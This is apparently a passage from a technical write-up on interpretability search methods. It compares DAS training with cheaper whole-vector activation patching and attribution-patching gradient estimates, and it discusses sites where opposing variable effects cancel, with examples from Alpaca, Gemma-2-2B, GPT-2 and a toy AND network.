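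If the first seed finds nothing at a site and patching has no effect there either, there is little reason to run two more. Running one seed at all 84 Alpaca sites and two more at the best five would take 94 runs, compared with 252 for three seeds at every site. The first runs could also be short, because IIA rose early in the successful searches and the remaining training mostly narrowed the mask. However, a single unlucky seed could rule out a good site.

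### Patching first and training afterwards

Whole-vector patching takes so much less compute than DAS that it can cover the entire grid before any training starts. Patching 1,000 pairs at the same tokens in all 32 layers of Alpaca, then running DAS with three seeds at the five best sites, would take about 3.1 million forward passes. The original sweep took 45 million per hypothesis and covered only seven layers.

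Chang and colleagues measured the saving from choosing layers by activation patching before training DAS. They used MIB's multiple-choice colour questions and searched Gemma-2-2B, only at the last token, for two variables: the correct option's position and its letter. In the full search, they trained DAS for each variable at 26 layers and ten ranks, which took 520 training runs. In the shorter search, they first swapped the whole activation at each layer to choose one layer per variable, then trained DAS there at the same ten ranks, which took 20 runs.

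One method chooses the layer by recording how each whole-layer swap changes the network's output and how changing each variable changes the high-level model's output. It then matches variables to layers with optimal transport, which pairs up two collections at the lowest total cost. For each variable, it patches the six best-matching layers on a separate set of pairs and keeps the one with the highest IIA.

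The table includes two methods that don't use DAS. One learns a mask over principal components, and the other selects groups of components with the same matching procedure. Scores are percentages, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | DAS runs | Minutes | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 520 | 510 | 92.2 | 87.0 |
| DAS at the preselected layer | 20 | 25 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
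| Mask over principal components | 0 | 15 | 77.0 | 94.4 |
| Matched groups of principal components | 0 | 68 | 76.4 | 95.8 |

Preselection makes the search about 20 times faster by cutting the number of runs by a factor of 26, to 20. At about a minute each, these runs take roughly 20 of the search's 25 minutes, and choosing the layers takes most of the rest. Preselection lowers the score by four points for the position and hardly at all for the letter. The four-point drop may partly be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds is 5.4 points with preselection and 2.8 without.

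The factor of 20 depends on comparison with an exhaustive search. A researcher who tried only six layers and three ranks would need 36 runs, or about 35 minutes, so preselection would save much less time. But that coarse sweep could easily skip the best layer. The times are also lower than the experiment's total time, because they exclude loading the model and some methods share early stages.

For the letter, the patching results suggest that DAS wasn't needed. Swapping the whole activation at layer 24 gave between 96.5% and 98.5% on the pairs used for selection, about ten points above either DAS search. The DAS scores come from different pairs, and the patching scores benefit a little from selection, but that can hardly explain a gap of ten points. For the position, the best whole-layer swaps gave only 69% to 78%, so a trained subspace had room to do better. Patching first can also show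 which variables are worth a search.

The saving is smaller on a smaller task. A recurrent network with 16 hidden units adds two four-bit numbers in four steps, and the variables are the three carries. Preselecting one step per carry reduces the number of DAS runs from 60 to 15 and the time from 54.7 to 15.2 seconds, and both searches reach 99.1%. The saving roughly equals the number of sites that preselection removes, so it should be greatest on a large grid of layers and tokens.

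Ranking sites can still go badly wrong. Ordinary optimal transport, which has to match every layer to something, selected layer 6 for the position in all five seeds, and swapping that layer gave an IIA of 0%. A version that can leave layers unmatched selected layer 17 or 19.

Ranking sites directly by the IIA of each swap may work as well as optimal transport. Chang and colleagues tried both in an ablation that matched blocks of neurons without DAS. Direct ranking averaged 85.3% in 24 minutes. Optimal transport averaged 83.3% in 49 minutes with their default measure of effects and 86.2% in 41 minutes with another. Most of the benefit seems to come from patching before training, and someone with only 26 layers can patch them all and compare the scores.

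### Gradient estimates of patching

Exact patching takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of sites. Alpaca has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, so there are 12,288 sites across a dozen tokens. Patching 1,000 pairs at every site would take 12.3 million forward passes, as much compute as 68 DAS runs.

Attribution patching replaces these passes with an estimate. Let M be a graded score such as the logit difference, g its gradient with respect to the base activation at a site, and δ = h_source − h_base. The estimated effect of the swap is

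M(h_base + δ) − M(h_base) ≈ g·δ

A single backward pass gives the gradient g at every site. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and *AtP* (2024) count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many sites there are. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the same reduction as going from O(nk) to O(n) passes for n examples and k components. For the 12,288 combinations of head and token, the total falls from 12.3 million passes to a few thousand.

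The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a quadratic term, which accounts for most of it, and a smaller cubic remainder. A Hessian-vector product, which is one extra calculation with second derivatives, gives the quadratic term. But an exact patch at one site takes only one altered pass, so a correction saves work only if it covers many sites at once.

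The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the test error to four components. Components with large errors on a calibration set also tend to have large errors on test prompts. A researcher could therefore patch a small sample exactly, find the components where the estimate fails, and keep patching those exactly while using gradients for the rest.

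Gradient estimates save little compute in a DAS sweep over the residual stream. Exact patching at all 384 sites takes only as much compute as two DAS runs, and it has no approximation error. Gradient estimates are more useful for a first pass over heads or neurons, followed by exact patching of the best candidates.

### Sites where two effects cancel

Both exact patching and its gradient estimate can miss a site that contains the variable, because the whole vector may carry another variable with the opposite effect. The two-neuron AND network shows how this happens. In terms of its two variables, its output is

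1.28·P + 0.60·Q − 1.8

Suppose the search is looking for Q, with [1,0] as the base and [0,1] as the source. Copying the source's value of Q into the base gives P = 1 and Q = 1, so the predicted answer is true.

| Part swapped | Change due to P | Change due to Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.52, false |
| Whole vector | −1.28 | +0.60 | −1.20, false |
| Direction for Q | 0 | +0.60 | +0.08, true |

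The whole-vector swap leaves the answer at false because the loss of P outweighs the gain of Q. Over all sixteen pairs, it gives the right answer no more often than no swap, while swapping only the direction for Q always does. Keeping only sites with an IIA above the no-swap baseline would therefore discard this site.

Two changes that need little extra compute would make it possible to keep the filter. One is to look for any change in the output, whether or not it matches the prediction, since the whole-vector swap moves the output here from −0.52 to −1.20. This test fails only if the effects cancel almost exactly on most pairs. The other is to use pairs that differ only in the target variable. With [1,1] as the source, P stays the same, and the whole-vector swap gives the predicted answer.

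If a site has no effect even on pairs like these, a subspace that does have one is more likely to be misleading than hidden. To a first approximation, swapping along a unit vector v changes the score by (g·v)(v·δ). If v points halfway between g and δ, this equals

(|g||δ| + g·δ)/2

where |g| and |δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. When the whole-vector effect g·δ is zero, the swap along v still has an effect of half |g||δ|. For a single pair, then, almost any site has a direction that appears to work, even if the network makes no use of the variable there. Only a direction that works across many varied pairs is interesting, and the one in GPT-2's MLP shows that even this isn't enough.

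Skipping such sites is therefore a reasonable risk. A researcher can estimate how large it is by running DAS at a few randomly chosen sites that the filter rejected and testing the results on held-out pairs, which adds only a few runs. If DAS succeeds at several of these sites on pairs where other variables also change, the filter is too strict, and the sweep should include more sites.
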